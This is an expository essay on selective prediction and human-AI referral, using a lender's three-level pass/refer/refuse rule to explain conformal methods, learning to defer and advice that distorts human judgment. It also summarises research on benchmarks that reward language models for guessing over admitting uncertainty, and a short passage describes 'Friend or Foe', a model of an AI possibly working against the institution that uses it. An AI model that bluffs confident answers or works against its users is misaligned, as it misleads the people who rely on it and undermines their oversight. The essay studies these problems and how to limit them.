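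*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) uses a different approach, based on a method for keeping an average loss below a limit. The original version of that method works only if the loss never rises as the threshold rises, but selective risk, the error rate among the answers kept, can rise. For example, if a machine gives ten answers and only the most confident one is wrong, keeping just the five most confident answers raises the error rate from 10% to 20%.

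Angelopoulos gives each case a loss of 0 for a right answer, 1 for a wrong answer and α for an abstention, where α is the target error rate. The average loss is at most α exactly when the selective risk is at most α. With n calibration cases, the average can exceed α by no more than

2 × max(α, 1 − α) × E[K] / (n + 1),

where K is the largest number of places the threshold moves in the ranking when someone removes one case. If α is 0.05, n is 1,000 and K averages 3, the excess is at most about 0.6 percentage points over all cases. At 80% coverage, this is about 0.7 points among the answered cases.

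K is usually small when a model ranks cases well. But if the error rate is near the target at every level of confidence, adding or removing one case can move the threshold a long way. The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration samples, whereas Geifman and El-Yaniv limit the chance of drawing a sample whose threshold misses the target. A lender that sets its threshold once a year would probably prefer their guarantee, because it relies on a single sample all year.

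### Prediction sets that contain both labels

Conformal prediction produces a set of labels instead of a single answer, and guarantees that the set contains the true label at a chosen rate, such as 95%. For a loan, the set can be "good", "bad", both or empty. A natural rule is to pass the applicant if the set contains only "good", refuse if it contains only "bad", and refer if it contains both. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) looks for a way to make sets of two or more labels rarer, since they may require human intervention.

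To build the sets, the lender calculates 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true label for each held-out case. It then chooses q so that about 95% of these numbers are at most q. For a new applicant with risk score p, the set includes "good" if p is at most q, and "bad" if 1 − p is at most q.

If q is 0.7, applicants between 0.3 and 0.7 get both labels. If the model is more accurate and q is 0.3, applicants between 0.3 and 0.7 get an empty set, because neither label is probable enough. The lender should refer those applicants too. The band is centred on 0.5 in both cases.

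Separate values of q for good and bad cases can move the band. With 0.259 for "good" and 0.959 for "bad", both labels enter the set for scores between 0.041 and 0.259, the loan officer's band in the earlier example. But the guarantees would then concern the share of good applicants who score above 0.259 and the share of bad ones who score below 0.041. The method doesn't account for costs, so the lender would still have to work out the band from its costs and then choose the guarantees to match.

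The word "coverage" can mislead here, because in work on conformal prediction it means the share of sets that contain the true label, not the share of automatic decisions that are right. Suppose 950 of 1,000 applicants' sets contain the true label, and 400 of the sets contain both labels and are therefore always right. If no sets are empty, all 50 failures are among the 600 applicants with a single label, and the machine gets 8.3% of its automatic decisions wrong.

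*Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) describes a conformal method that also has two thresholds, but they do not define a middle band. A person first lists the plausible labels for every case. The machine then uses one threshold to remove labels from the list and the other to add labels that the person left out.

### Silence has a fixed price

A rule for abstention assigns the same cost to every abstention. This is reasonable for the website with instant loan quotes if each visitor who gets no quote costs it about the same. The cost of a referral, however, depends on what the reviewer does next. For the loan officer in the earlier example, it is 0.3 + 1.7p, so it rises with the applicant's risk.

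Suppose the lender overlooks this and sets the cost of every referral at 0.47, the correct figure for an applicant at 0.1. It would refer everyone between 0.052 and 0.53. The lower threshold is nearly right, but the officer would also get everyone between 0.259 and 0.53, whom the machine should refuse.

A risk-coverage curve contains no information about the reviewer. Two lenders with the same model have the same curve, and a target error rate would give them the same threshold, even if one employs excellent loan officers and the other poor ones.

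The usual measure of confidence causes a further problem. With two outcomes, it is the larger of p and 1 − p, so a cut-off at c refers everyone whose p is between 1 − c and c. This band is always centred on 0.5, so no value of c gives the band based on the lender's costs.

| Rule for referral | Resulting band |
|---|---|
| Expected cost with this loan officer | 0.041 to 0.259 |
| Fixed price of 0.47 for every referral | 0.052 to 0.53 |
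| Confidence below 0.959 | 0.041 to 0.959 |
| Confidence below 0.741 | 0.259 to 0.741 |

A cut-off of 0.959 gets the lower edge of the referral range right, but the machine then refers almost all the high-risk applicants to the officer. With a cut-off of 0.741, the machine refers none of the applicants it should. If it then acts on the more probable outcome, as selective classifiers usually do, it passes an applicant with a risk of 0.2 at an expected cost of 1.80, whereas a review would cost 0.64.

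The lender can keep the search procedure but rank applicants by how much a review would save, because Geifman and El-Yaniv assume nothing about the confidence score. However, their bound counts every mistake equally, which doesn't suit a lender whose false passes cost nine times as much as its false refusals. The lender would do better to run the search twice, once to limit the share of defaulters among automatic passes and once to limit the share of good applicants among automatic refusals, using half of δ each time. The second search needs outcomes that lenders rarely have.

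### Language models and "I don't know"

Language models can also abstain, but usually no person takes over the question when they do. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that the usual tests discourage abstaining. If a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, a guess never scores lower than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined give no credit for admitting uncertainty.

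They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a mistake. A model that is right with probability q can expect

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is positive exactly when q is above t. The penalty is 1 at t = 0.5, 3 at t = 0.75 and 9 at t = 0.9. (The 2025 paper gives 2 for the middle value, which doesn't fit its own formula.) At t = 0.9 this is the lender's two-level rule with a = 1 and b = 9: act only if the chance of a bad result is below 0.1.

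Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested stated thresholds on four leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, with 4,326 factual questions. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by never answering. In a simple external check, the same model answered each question twice, judged whether the two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. At a penalty of 1, this raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30 and Gemini 3 Pro's from 0.46 to 0.55.

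A model can abstain often even if the threshold has little effect on when it abstains. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four small open models. At t = 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, the models abstained slightly less at the higher threshold, when they should have abstained more.

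Moon then took the threshold out of the prompt. The model gave its best answer and rated whether that answer was correct, and a separate step converted the rating into a calibrated probability and compared it with t. Coverage was now 46% at t = 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. This method clearly beat the "I abstain" instruction at 0.5, but the difference was uncertain at 0.75 and small at 0.9. These results suggest that it is easier to control how often a model answers than to make its answers useful.

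Training a model to apply the threshold itself gave fragile results. One model that Moon trained on thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9 answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at the more lenient 0.3. Adding the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words" raised the share it answered at 0.75 from 1% to more than 93%. With training on four thresholds, lower thresholds mostly led to more answers, as they should, but the extra sentence still stopped the model from abstaining.

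In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) compared training a model to abstain with training a separate selector to judge its answers. The model was Qwen3-14B, and the selector learned from 8,000 of its answers to trivia questions. Compared with the model's own calibrated confidence, the selector raised coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut selective risk from 23.0% to 14.5%. This combination suggests that the selector ranked the answers better than the confidence scores did, and rescaling those scores could hardly have had the same effect. Training the model itself to abstain brought no consistent gain. On a second set of questions, though, the selector still did worse than never answering.

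These tests did not include the strongest models of late 2026, which may follow a stated threshold better. For now, a lender that uses a language model to read applications should be wary of writing "refer anyone above 4% risk" in the prompt. It is safer to get a score, check it against past cases and apply the two thresholds in ordinary code.

### Miscalibration and drift

A threshold that the lender derives from costs fails when the scores near it are wrong. Suppose an applicant has a score of 0.03 but a true default probability of 0.08. The machine passes the application because the score is below 0.041. The lender expects this to cost $270, against about $350 for a review. At the true probability, passing costs an average of 0.08 × $9,000 = $720, and a review would cost $300 + 0.08 × $1,700, or about $440. The lender therefore loses an average of about $280 on each such applicant by not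 referring the case to the officer.

The same happens at the upper edge. An applicant with a score of 0.3 and a true probability of 0.2 gets an automatic refusal, which costs 0.80, when a review would cost 0.64. Other errors are harmless because they don't change the decision. If the score is 0.06 and the true probability is 0.12, the officer reads the file either way, and if the score is 0.45 and the true probability is 0.9, refusal is right in both cases. A model's average calibration error can therefore be a poor guide to how much its miscalibration costs.

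The lender can check the lower edge from its own records. Among 500 borrowers who passed with scores near 0.03, it should see about 15 defaults. If it sees 40, the true rate is near 8%, and it should recalibrate the scores or lower the edge. The check is slow because loans take months or years to go bad. It doesn't work at the upper edge, because refused applicants leave no repayment record.

Scores can also become less accurate over time. If the overall default rate doubles from 5% to 10%, Elkan's correction turns a score of 0.03 into about 0.06, which is inside the band. A lender that can't correct the scores could instead move the band's edges from 0.041 and 0.259 to about 0.020 and 0.142 on the old scale. If it does neither, the machine will keep giving the same kinds of applicants the same scores and passing them.

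Guarantees from held-out data assume that new cases resemble the held-out ones, so they don't protect against drift. Conformal methods need only exchangeability, which means that the old and new cases could swap places without changing their joint distribution. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) describes this as weaker than the usual assumption of independent draws from one distribution, but neither assumption holds when a recession makes new cases differ from the old ones.

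In Moon's experiment, when the calibration came from one set of trivia questions and the test questions from another, the external threshold at t = 0.75 let through 29% of the answers and scored below a policy of never answering. When the two sets were swapped, the threshold was too cautious and did no such harm. A lender that moves into a new market can't know beforehand whether its threshold will be too loose or too cautious.

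Noorani and colleagues deal with drift by adjusting their thresholds after every case. With a target of 5% misses and a step size of 0.01, the threshold for including labels rises by 0.0095 when the prediction set misses the true label and falls by 0.0005 when the set contains it, so the changes balance when one case in twenty is a miss. This requires no assumption about how the cases change, but it does require prompt outcomes. It would suit a hospital that gets a laboratory result the next day better than a lender that waits two years.

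They also point out that people change how they work as they learn what the machine is good at. In a referral system, this could shift the officer's error rates, e and m. The correct edges would then change even if the risk scores stayed perfectly accurate, so the lender should periodically remeasure both its reviewers and its model.

### Scores from a system whose objective is unknown

All these corrections assume that the machine's errors are accidental. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) considers an AI that may be working against the institution that uses it. The institution knows how often a treatment succeeds in each group of patients, treats when success is more likely than failure, and can limit what the AI sees and how many people it selects. In the paper's example, the success rates are 4/9 for patients aged 18 to 39, 7/10 for those aged 40 to 75 and 1/10 for those over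 75. As the institution gives more weight to the worst case, it stops relying on the AI for the oldest group first and for the youngest last. Information about individuals is most useful when the group's success rate is close to 1/2, because treating everyone and treating no one are then about equally good. The model compares using the AI with making a single decision for the whole group, so the result doesn't settle which individual cases should go to a reviewer.

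## Second view: refer the cases a person handles better

On the second view, the value of referring a case depends on how much less often a person would get it wrong than the machine, because a referral replaces the machine's decision with the person's. Cost formulas and abstention thresholds both choose cases for referral by the machine's score, but the score can indicate high uncertainty about a case that a person would get wrong just as often.

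Suppose every mistake counts as a loss of 1 and every review as a loss of 0.05. An institution has 100 coin-toss cases, on which the machine and the reviewer are each wrong half the time, and 100 checkable cases, which a phone call usually settles. On the checkable cases, the machine is wrong 10% of the time and the reviewer 2%.

| Policy | Cost of coin-toss cases | Cost of checkable cases | Total |
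|---|---|---|---|
| Refer nothing | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Refer the coin-toss cases | 55 | 10 | 65 |
| Refer the checkable cases | 50 | 7 | 57 |
| Refer everything | 55 | 7 | 62 |

Referring the cases the machine is least sure about means referring the coin tosses, which does worse than having no reviewer at all. Measuring the reviewer's average performance doesn't fix this. The reviewer errs on 26% of the 200 cases, so a review looks worthwhile only where the machine errs more than 31% of the time, which is again just the coin tosses. The best policy refers the cases on which the machine is 90% sure.

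The lender has the same problem with its two applicants at 0.1. The officer can check one of them by phoning an employer but can only guess about the other. If the officer turns down 2% of good applicants and passes 5% of bad ones when a phone check is possible, referring the first applicant costs $263 on average, against $900 for either automatic decision. Referring the second costs $1,100. Because both applicants have the same score, no pair of thresholds can separate them. The phone call would be worth making even for an applicant at 0.5, well outside the officer's usual band, because referral would cost $435 and automatic refusal $500. Under the second view, there are therefore still three outcomes, but the referred cases no longer have to form a band of scores.

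### Learning to defer

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, gave this approach its name, learning to defer. Their machine either decides a case or outputs "PASS", which hands the case to a person, so their "PASS" is a referral and not an approval. Training minimises the loss of the whole process:

total loss = Σ [(1 − s) × machine's loss + s × person's loss],

where s is 1 for a referred case and 0 otherwise. Methods in Chow's tradition have the same form, except that a fixed penalty replaces the person's loss. The difference matters for a machine that is bad at detecting melanomas without pigment. With a fixed penalty it would refer them all, but if the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the machine should decide.

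Madras and colleagues tested this on records of American defendants, where the task was to predict reoffending. They simulated the judge with a second model and reversed 30% of its predictions for younger defendants. This judge was less accurate overall than the machine, yet the best combination of the two beat either alone. The learned rule sent the judge more of the older defendants and fewer of the younger ones. Madras and colleagues did not include the design with two thresholds on the score in this test, because it can't adjust to a person whose accuracy differs between groups.

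The simulated judge's extra information was whether the defendant had gone on to commit a violent offence, which no real judge could know at the hearing. The experiment shows that the method can find a person's strengths when they are large and follow a simple pattern, but a real judge's private information is probably patchier.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derived the best possible rule for the case where all mistakes cost the same. The machine should refer a case with features x when

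P(person is right | x) ≥ the machine's highest label probability given x.

This assumes that the machine's probabilities are correct. If a review costs c, the institution subtracts c from the left side. With c = 0.05, the checkable cases give 0.98 − 0.05 = 0.93, which is above 0.90, so the machine refers them. The coin tosses give 0.45, which is below 0.50, so it does not refer them.

Minimising the number of errors directly is computationally hard, so Mozannar and Sontag train a network on a smoother substitute. They add "refer" to the list of possible labels. On every training case the loss pushes up the output for the true label, and on cases that the person got right it also pushes up the output for "refer":

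loss = −log(output for the true label) − [person was right] × log(output for "refer"),

where the bracket is 1 if the person was right and 0 if not. At the minimum, each label's output is its probability divided by 1 + P(person is right), and the output for "refer" is P(person is right) divided by the same number. For a checkable case the outputs are 0.90/1.98, 0.10/1.98 and 0.98/1.98, or about 0.45, 0.05 and 0.49. "Refer" is the largest, as it should be. For a coin toss all three are 1/3, and any cost of review would break the tie in favour of the machine.

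### Why training the machine alone is not enough

A simpler approach is to train the machine as usual, train a second model to predict when the person is right, and refer a case when the person is more likely to be right than the machine. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, this also leads to the best rule. But real models have limited capacity, and a machine trained alone uses some of it on cases that will be referred to the person.

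Suppose the lender has 600 salaried and 400 self-employed applicants, and its model is too simple to fit both groups well. If the model is trained on everyone, it errs on 15% of each group. If it is trained only for the self-employed, it errs on 5% of them and 40% of the salaried. Used alone, the specialised model makes 260 errors and the general one makes 150. But if an officer decides the salaried applicants' cases and errs on 2% of them, the total is 32 errors with the specialised model and 72 with the general one.

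Mozannar and Sontag built an artificial test along these lines, with two groups and models that could only draw straight boundaries. Over 200 random versions, joint training beat the two-model approach by an average of 6.4 percentage points. Joint training also did better when data was scarce. On CIFAR-10 photographs, with a simulated expert who knew five of the ten categories, joint training on 2,000 images gave 70% accuracy, compared with 62% for separate training.

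The advantage was smaller on richer data. Mozannar and Sontag classified tweets as hate speech, offensive or neither, with a simulated reviewer who was less accurate on some dialects, and the two methods scored 92.9% and 92.4%.

Another test used about fifty human labels for each photograph and drew one at random to stand for the reviewer's answer. These answers were right 95.2% of the time. Joint training gave 96.3% accuracy overall and the two-model approach 95.1%, slightly worse than leaving everything to people. But the jointly trained system referred 48% of the images and the other system only 21%. Per 100 images, that is about 28 more reviews to avoid 1.2 errors. If a review counts as 0.05 of an error, the extra reviews count as 1.4 errors, so the more accurate system is the worse choice. Mozannar and Sontag did not penalize reviews in this test, and a system trained with a penalty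 would have referred fewer images. Even so, the accuracy figures are misleading without the referral rates.

In the tweet experiment, Mozannar and Sontag also measured how much more often each decision-maker wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English than other tweets. The gap was 23 percentage points for the machine alone and 3 for a reviewer who was equally accurate on both kinds of tweet. When the two-model approach divided the tweets between them, the gap for the whole process rose to 45 points, and joint training didn't reduce it by much. Checking the machine and the reviewers separately can therefore miss bias, so an institution has to check their combined decisions.

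### The eye-disease experiment

*The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) reports the best-known test that uses doctors' own judgments. The task was to decide from photographs of the back of the eye whether a patient with diabetes had retinal damage serious enough to need a specialist. Several doctors had graded each photograph independently, and a group of doctors had then discussed it and agreed on a grade, which served as the correct answer.

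The doctors erred on about 5.5% of photographs and the machine on about 4%, so full automation would be better than relying on the doctors alone. Dividing the photographs between them reduced the error rate further, to about 3.5%, because on about 5% of the photographs the doctors were less likely to err than the machine.

To divide the photographs, Raghu and colleagues trained one network to predict the machine's errors and another to predict the doctors'. They ranked the photographs by the difference between the two predictions and gave the machine those where its advantage was greatest. Then they tried every possible size for the machine's share.

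Part of the improvement comes from extra readings rather than from this sorting. The doctors' total workload stayed the same, so each photograph that went to the machine freed a doctor to read one of the others again. If doctors have time for an average of one reading per photograph, automating half of the photographs allows two readings of each of the rest, and automating 80% allows five. Several doctors voting on a hard photograph should do better than one. A hospital that automated the easy cases and cut its staff in proportion would lose this part of the gain.

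Raghu and colleagues also ranked the photographs by the actual difference in error rates, calculated from the agreed grades. This worked clearly better than ranking by the predicted difference. A working system couldn't do this because it would need the correct answers in advance, but the gap shows how much poor predictions weaken the method. The predictions may be poor partly because the network for doctors' errors learned from cases where doctors disagreed. Disagreement is a reasonable sign of difficulty, but it misses cases where doctors agree on a wrong answer.

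This experiment also gives the first view some support. Ranking the photographs by the machine's uncertainty alone, measured as p × (1 − p), also beat both full automation and doctors alone. The machine made no errors on a set this ranking picked out, which contained 35% of the photographs, and the two-network method raised that share to 44%. So an institution that regards a machine's mistake as many times worse than a doctor's could still automate a large share of cases, though the test set was small and the machine might still make errors in practice.

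### How finely the rule must sort cases

Comparing the machine with the person requires knowing where each is better. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, worked out how detailed this knowledge must be. They treat the referral rule as sorting cases into groups and estimating the person's chance of being right in each. They prove that, if these estimates are calibrated, the rule is the best possible one exactly when no group mixes cases that should go to the person with cases that should stay with the machine.

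Suppose 1,000 applications all fall in one group, and the machine is right on 90% of them. The officer is right on 98% of the 500 where the employer answers the phone and on 70% of the other 500. The officer's average is 84%, so the rule refers none of them, and the machine makes 100 errors. A rule that separated the two halves would refer the first 500 and leave 60 errors, 10 by the officer and 50 by the machine. The 84% estimate is perfectly calibrated but too coarse to be useful.

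If the files contain some sign of which employers will answer, the lender can divide the group further. But often the only way to find out is for the officer to call. Nalisnick and colleagues show that some loss then remains however good the referral rule is, unless the unseen information never changes whether the machine or the officer does better.

A person can outperform an ideal model of the recorded data only by using information that isn't in the data, and the referral rule lacks that information too. If the person has no such information, a rule detailed enough to track their expertise in every case would come close to reproducing it, and the institution might not need the person. Most machines are far from ideal, so learning to defer can still help in many situations between these extremes. But it probably works best when the person's advantage is linked to something in the recorded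 data, such as the type of employment, and it probably misses much of what makes experienced staff valuable.

### Who should draw the boundary

The officer may know things that the machine doesn't, so one option is to let the person choose which cases to hand over. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* analyses this arrangement. The person groups cases that look alike to them into categories, and hands over a whole category if the machine does better on it on average. The designer has to build a machine that does well in the categories people hand over.

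In the paper's main example there are 16 equally likely situations, and the right action in each is a number. The loss is the squared distance from that number. The person can tell apart four categories, and in one of them the right action is always 40, so the person makes no errors there. Used alone, a machine built to do well everywhere has an average loss of 202, while one built to ignore the category the person handles perfectly has an average loss of about 268. But when the person keeps that category and hands the rest to the machine, the average loss is 54.5 with the first machine and 5.3 with the second.

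Finding the best machine is hard because the designer must choose which categories to give up, and each choice changes how the machine should act in all the others. With 20 categories, there are about a million combinations. The paper proves that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large instance in a reasonable time. The problem becomes manageable if the person's and the machine's information are independent and the right action is the sum of two parts, one that depends on what the person observes and one that depends on what the machine observes. It is also manageable if either side has only a few pieces of information that the other lacks.

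A designer could instead release a general machine, see where people use it, retrain it for those categories and repeat. This process always settles on a design, but not always the best one. In one example, it ends with a machine for two categories when the best machine would specialise in a third. In simulations with simple linear tasks, the results were close to the best as the number of features grew. If a firm wants people to use its machine as much as possible, it may choose a design that is much worse for the team than the best one.

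In the model, people know in which categories the machine is better. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, found that people often don't know this. In two main studies with 902 participants, people and a machine classified photographs of everyday objects and animals, choosing from ten labels. Either side could hand an image to the other. The combination beat the machine alone when the machine delegated to people, even people who performed poorly, but not when people delegated to the machine.

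Fügener and colleagues taught some of the participants to answer when certain and delegate when uncertain. The participants weren't hostile to the machine, and those taught the rule followed it consistently. But their results improved only slightly, because they misjudged which images they could classify. They kept some images that they got wrong and delegated others that they would have got right. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* relies on people knowing their own strengths, so this result is a serious problem for it. Loan officers who see how their decisions turn out might judge themselves better than these participants did, though.

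The machine's success also gives some support to the first view. *Collaboration and delegation between humans and AI*, which describes very similar experiments, reports that the best results came when the machine delegated the cases it was uncertain about, without needing a model of the person's abilities. This probably worked because many of the images that confuse a machine are easy for people, which may not be true of loan files.

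People can also decide in advance which kinds of cases to leave to the machine. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) asked 240 online workers to act as moderators and write keyword rules for when to trust a machine that detects abusive comments. The system reported a comment if it contained one of the keywords and the machine classified it as abusive. For comparison, some participants wrote rules that reported every comment with a given word, as Reddit moderators already do.

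The machine was trained on Wikipedia comments, and Lai and colleagues tested the rules on other Wikipedia comments and on comments from Reddit. On both, the keyword rules had higher precision (the share of reported comments that were abusive) than the machine alone. On Wikipedia they also beat the rules that ignored the machine, but they didn't on Reddit, where the machine was much weaker.

Some of the best rules were not obvious. The "you" rule worked well on Wikipedia because the machine was good at detecting whether the word was part of an attack. A stricter confidence threshold did not help much on Reddit, where about two in five of the machine's reports were wrong even when it reported only comments that it scored above 0.93. A person who looks at examples can find kinds of comment that the machine classifies reliably, which its scores may not reveal.

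The participants were not working moderators, and they had to write rules without seeing how accurate the rules were. A list of the words that most influenced the machine helped them work faster but seems to have led some to choose common words with poor precision. The system also ignored comments outside the rules instead of sending them to anyone. The experiment shows that people can mark out where to trust a machine, but it doesn't show that they would handle the remaining comments better than the machine.

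### What it takes to estimate the difference

Supporters of the first view can accept that the difference in error between the machine and the person is what matters and still doubt that anyone can measure it. The machine gives a score for every case, but estimating the person's chance of being right requires a record of past decisions and the correct answers.

Such records need to be large. If the reviewer made 2 errors in 100 checkable cases, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%. Since the machine errs on 10% of these cases and a review counts as 0.05 of an error, referral is worthwhile only if the reviewer's error rate is below 5%, and 100 cases are too few to establish that. A lender with 20 types of file and five officers would have 100 such rates to estimate, and even 100 files for each would mean 10,000 reviewed files with known outcomes. Mozannar and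 Sontag also found, from their bound on the error of a learned rule, that learning when to defer to a fallible expert takes more data than learning when to abstain at a fixed penalty.

Lenders don't learn whether refused applicants would have repaid, which makes it hard to estimate how often the officer passes bad applicants, and harder still to estimate how often the officer refuses good ones. Once a referral rule is running, the officer also stops seeing the files that the machine decides, so the records won't show if the officer becomes better at them. The lender would have to send some of those files to the officer at random to keep its estimates up to date.

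Staff changes can make referral worse than using the machine alone, even when the machine's scores are as good as before. If the reviewer who errs on 2% of checkable cases is replaced by one who errs on 8%, each referral costs 0.13 instead of 0.07, while the machine alone would cost 0.10. Madras and colleagues suggest training on decisions from many people, since people tend to share some strengths and weaknesses. This would make the rule less sensitive to who is on duty, but it would also make less use of the best reviewers' particular strengths.

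These objections are strongest for a small lender with a few officers and loans that take years to go bad. A hospital that reads thousands of scans a week and gets laboratory results quickly could estimate the differences much better.

### When the two views agree

If the person errs at the same rate α on every case, and all mistakes cost 1, the machine should refer whenever its own chance of error is above α + c. This is Chow's rule with a different penalty. Madras and colleagues prove that the two training objectives are equivalent under these conditions. Data on the person's individual decisions then adds nothing beyond their average error rate.

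The lender's formulas require only that e and m be constant, which is a slightly weaker assumption. More generally, the two views lead to the same referrals whenever the reviewer's error rates depend only on the score. The referrals differ when the officer can judge some applicants better than others with the same score.

A lender can first test for this with a few broad groups. Suppose its officer turns down 5% of good salaried applicants and passes 10% of bad ones. For self-employed applicants, the figures are 30% and 50%. If each review costs $200, the formulas give salaried applicants a middle band from about 0.031 to 0.405. Self-employed applicants get no middle band, because reviewing one of their files is worth at most $180. The lender should use three levels for salaried applicants and a single threshold of 0.1 for the self-employed, even if its model is equally unsure about both.

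## Third view: a person decides every case and the three levels are advice

On the third view, the loan officer decides every case, including those the machine would decide alone on the first two views. "Pass", "refuse" and the neutral message are only advice. The officer can therefore use private information about every applicant, which no referral rule allows. But the lender has to pay for 1,000 reviews a day instead of a few hundred, and the outcome depends on how the officer responds to the advice.

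### A person who pays for going against the advice

McLaughlin and Spiess's model starts with an institution and a decision-maker who want the same thing. The institution chooses a rule that turns the machine's information into advice. The decision-maker sees the advice, combines it with their own information and passes or refuses the case. They know how the rule works and how reliable it is, so they read the advice correctly.

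The institution and the person differ only in their losses from a mistake. The institution loses *a* from a false refusal and *b* from a false pass, whatever the advice was. The person has the same losses, plus an extra loss if they made the mistake against the advice.

| Advice | Mistake | Cost to the institution | Cost as the person feels it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | False refusal | a | a + x |
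| Pass | False pass | b | b |
| Refuse | False refusal | a | a |
| Refuse | False pass | b | b + y |

The extra costs x and y are what the paper calls recommendation dependence: a reluctance to err against the advice, over and above what the advice tells the person about the case. They move the person's threshold. After "pass" advice, the person refuses if they think the probability of a bad case is above

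(a + x) / (a + b + x),

and after "refuse" advice they refuse if it is above

a / (a + b + y).

For the lender with a = 1 and b = 9, the right threshold is 0.1 whether the advice is "pass" or "refuse". If a mistake feels twice as bad to the officer when it goes against the advice, the officer uses a threshold of 0.18 after "pass" and 0.053 after "refuse". Suppose the officer has already taken "refuse" advice into account and still puts an applicant's risk at 0.08. The officer refuses because 0.08 is above 0.053, even though refusing costs the lender $920 on average and passing would cost $720.

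Fear of blame is one source of the extra costs. A doctor who departs from accepted practice and harms a patient is more exposed to a malpractice claim, and a manager who hires someone against the recommendation of a pre-employment test has more to explain if the employee performs badly. A doctor who orders an unnecessary test may annoy an insurer but is unlikely to be sued, so y is probably larger than x in most cases.

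The other source is loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size. People judge losses and gains against a reference point, and McLaughlin and Spiess assume that the advice sets it. If the officer weighs losses k times as heavily as gains, x equals (k − 1)a and y equals (k − 1)b. With k = 2, this gives the thresholds of 0.18 and 0.053 again. An institution could reduce blame by changing how it audits decisions, but loss aversion would affect even an officer whom nobody audits.

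Some institutions also place a burden on people who overrule the advice, even when they turn out to be right, for instance by requiring a written justification. If this burden on the officer has size d, the threshold after "refuse" advice becomes (a − d) / (a + b). The threshold is 0.05 at d = 0.5 and reaches zero at d = 1, where the officer refuses applicants who they know would repay. A lender that wants its officers to use their judgment should therefore keep any required justification short.

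### How advice can be worse than silence

Advice can hurt a person who understands it only when there are extra costs, because without them the person could always ignore it. Suppose an officer's own enquiries sort every hundred applicants into 80 with a 7.5% risk of default and 20 with a 70% risk. Without advice, the officer passes the 80 and refuses the 20. Six of the 80 default and six of the 20 would have repaid, so the lender loses $60,000.

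Suppose a useless machine marks files "refuse" at random. The officer knows that the mark carries no information, but the threshold on those files is 0.053 and the 80 better applicants are above it. The officer therefore refuses all 100 applicants, and the lender forgoes 80 good loans, worth $80,000. A machine with a little information would have to make up this loss before its advice was worth giving.

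McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in some settings every two-level rule does worse than no advice. This happens when both extra costs are very high and the machine has much less information than the person, who then follows poor advice closely and wastes their own better information.

### What the third level adds in a worked example

In the paper's main example, the person has a private signal H and the machine has a private signal M. Each is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, independently of the other, and a case is bad exactly when H + M is at least 1. Someone who saw both signals would never make a mistake. Given only the machine's signal, the probability of a bad case is M, so M is the machine's risk score. The loss figures below are calculated from this model with a = b = 1; McLaughlin and Spiess do not report them.

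Suppose the advice reveals only that M lies somewhere in a band of width w. The case is bad if H is above 1 − M, so the true dividing line for H lies somewhere in a range that is also w wide. When H is outside the range, the person knows the answer. When H is inside it, an undistorted person refuses if H is above the midpoint. On a square plot of H against M, the mistakes fill two right-angled triangles whose short sides are w/2. Their combined area, which is the band's contribution to the expected loss, is

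2 × ½ × (w/2)² = w²/4.

With no advice there is one band of width 1, and the loss is 1/4. Two bands of width 1/2 give a loss of 2 × 1/16 = 1/8, and three bands of width 1/3 give 3 × 1/36 = 1/12.

Next, let a false pass against "refuse" advice cost the person 2 more, so that y = 2 and x = 0. In the "refuse" band, the person now passes a case only if the probability that it is bad is at most 1 / (1 + 1 + 2) = 1/4. Their cut-off moves from the midpoint of the range to a quarter of the way along it. The triangles have short sides of w/4 and 3w/4, and the band contributes

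½ × (w/4)² + ½ × (3w/4)² = 5w²/16.

A "refuse" band now adds more to the loss than a "pass" band of the same width, so the institution should make it narrower. With two levels and a "refuse" band of width w, the total loss is (1 − w)²/4 + 5w²/16. The smallest loss is 5/36, at w = 4/9, so the machine should advise "refuse" when M is above 5/9. With three levels, the smallest loss is 5/56, with "pass" and neutral bands each 5/14 wide and a "refuse" band 2/7 wide, which puts the cut-offs at 5/14 and 5/7.

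| Extra cost to the person | Best two-level loss | Best three-level loss | Gain from the third level |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.125 | 0.083 | 0.042 |
| 2 for a false pass against "refuse" | 0.139 | 0.089 | 0.050 |
| Unlimited, for both mistakes against advice | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

The last row is an extreme case in which the person departs from the advice only when certain. Two-level advice is then no better than no advice, while three-level advice halves the loss.

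Most of the gain in the second row arises because the person learns more about M from a third message, as would someone with no fear of blame. (Such a person would do better still with four levels, with a loss of 1/16, and best with the exact score.) The extra 0.008 comes from giving distorting advice less often, since the share of cases marked "refuse" falls from 4/9 to 2/7.

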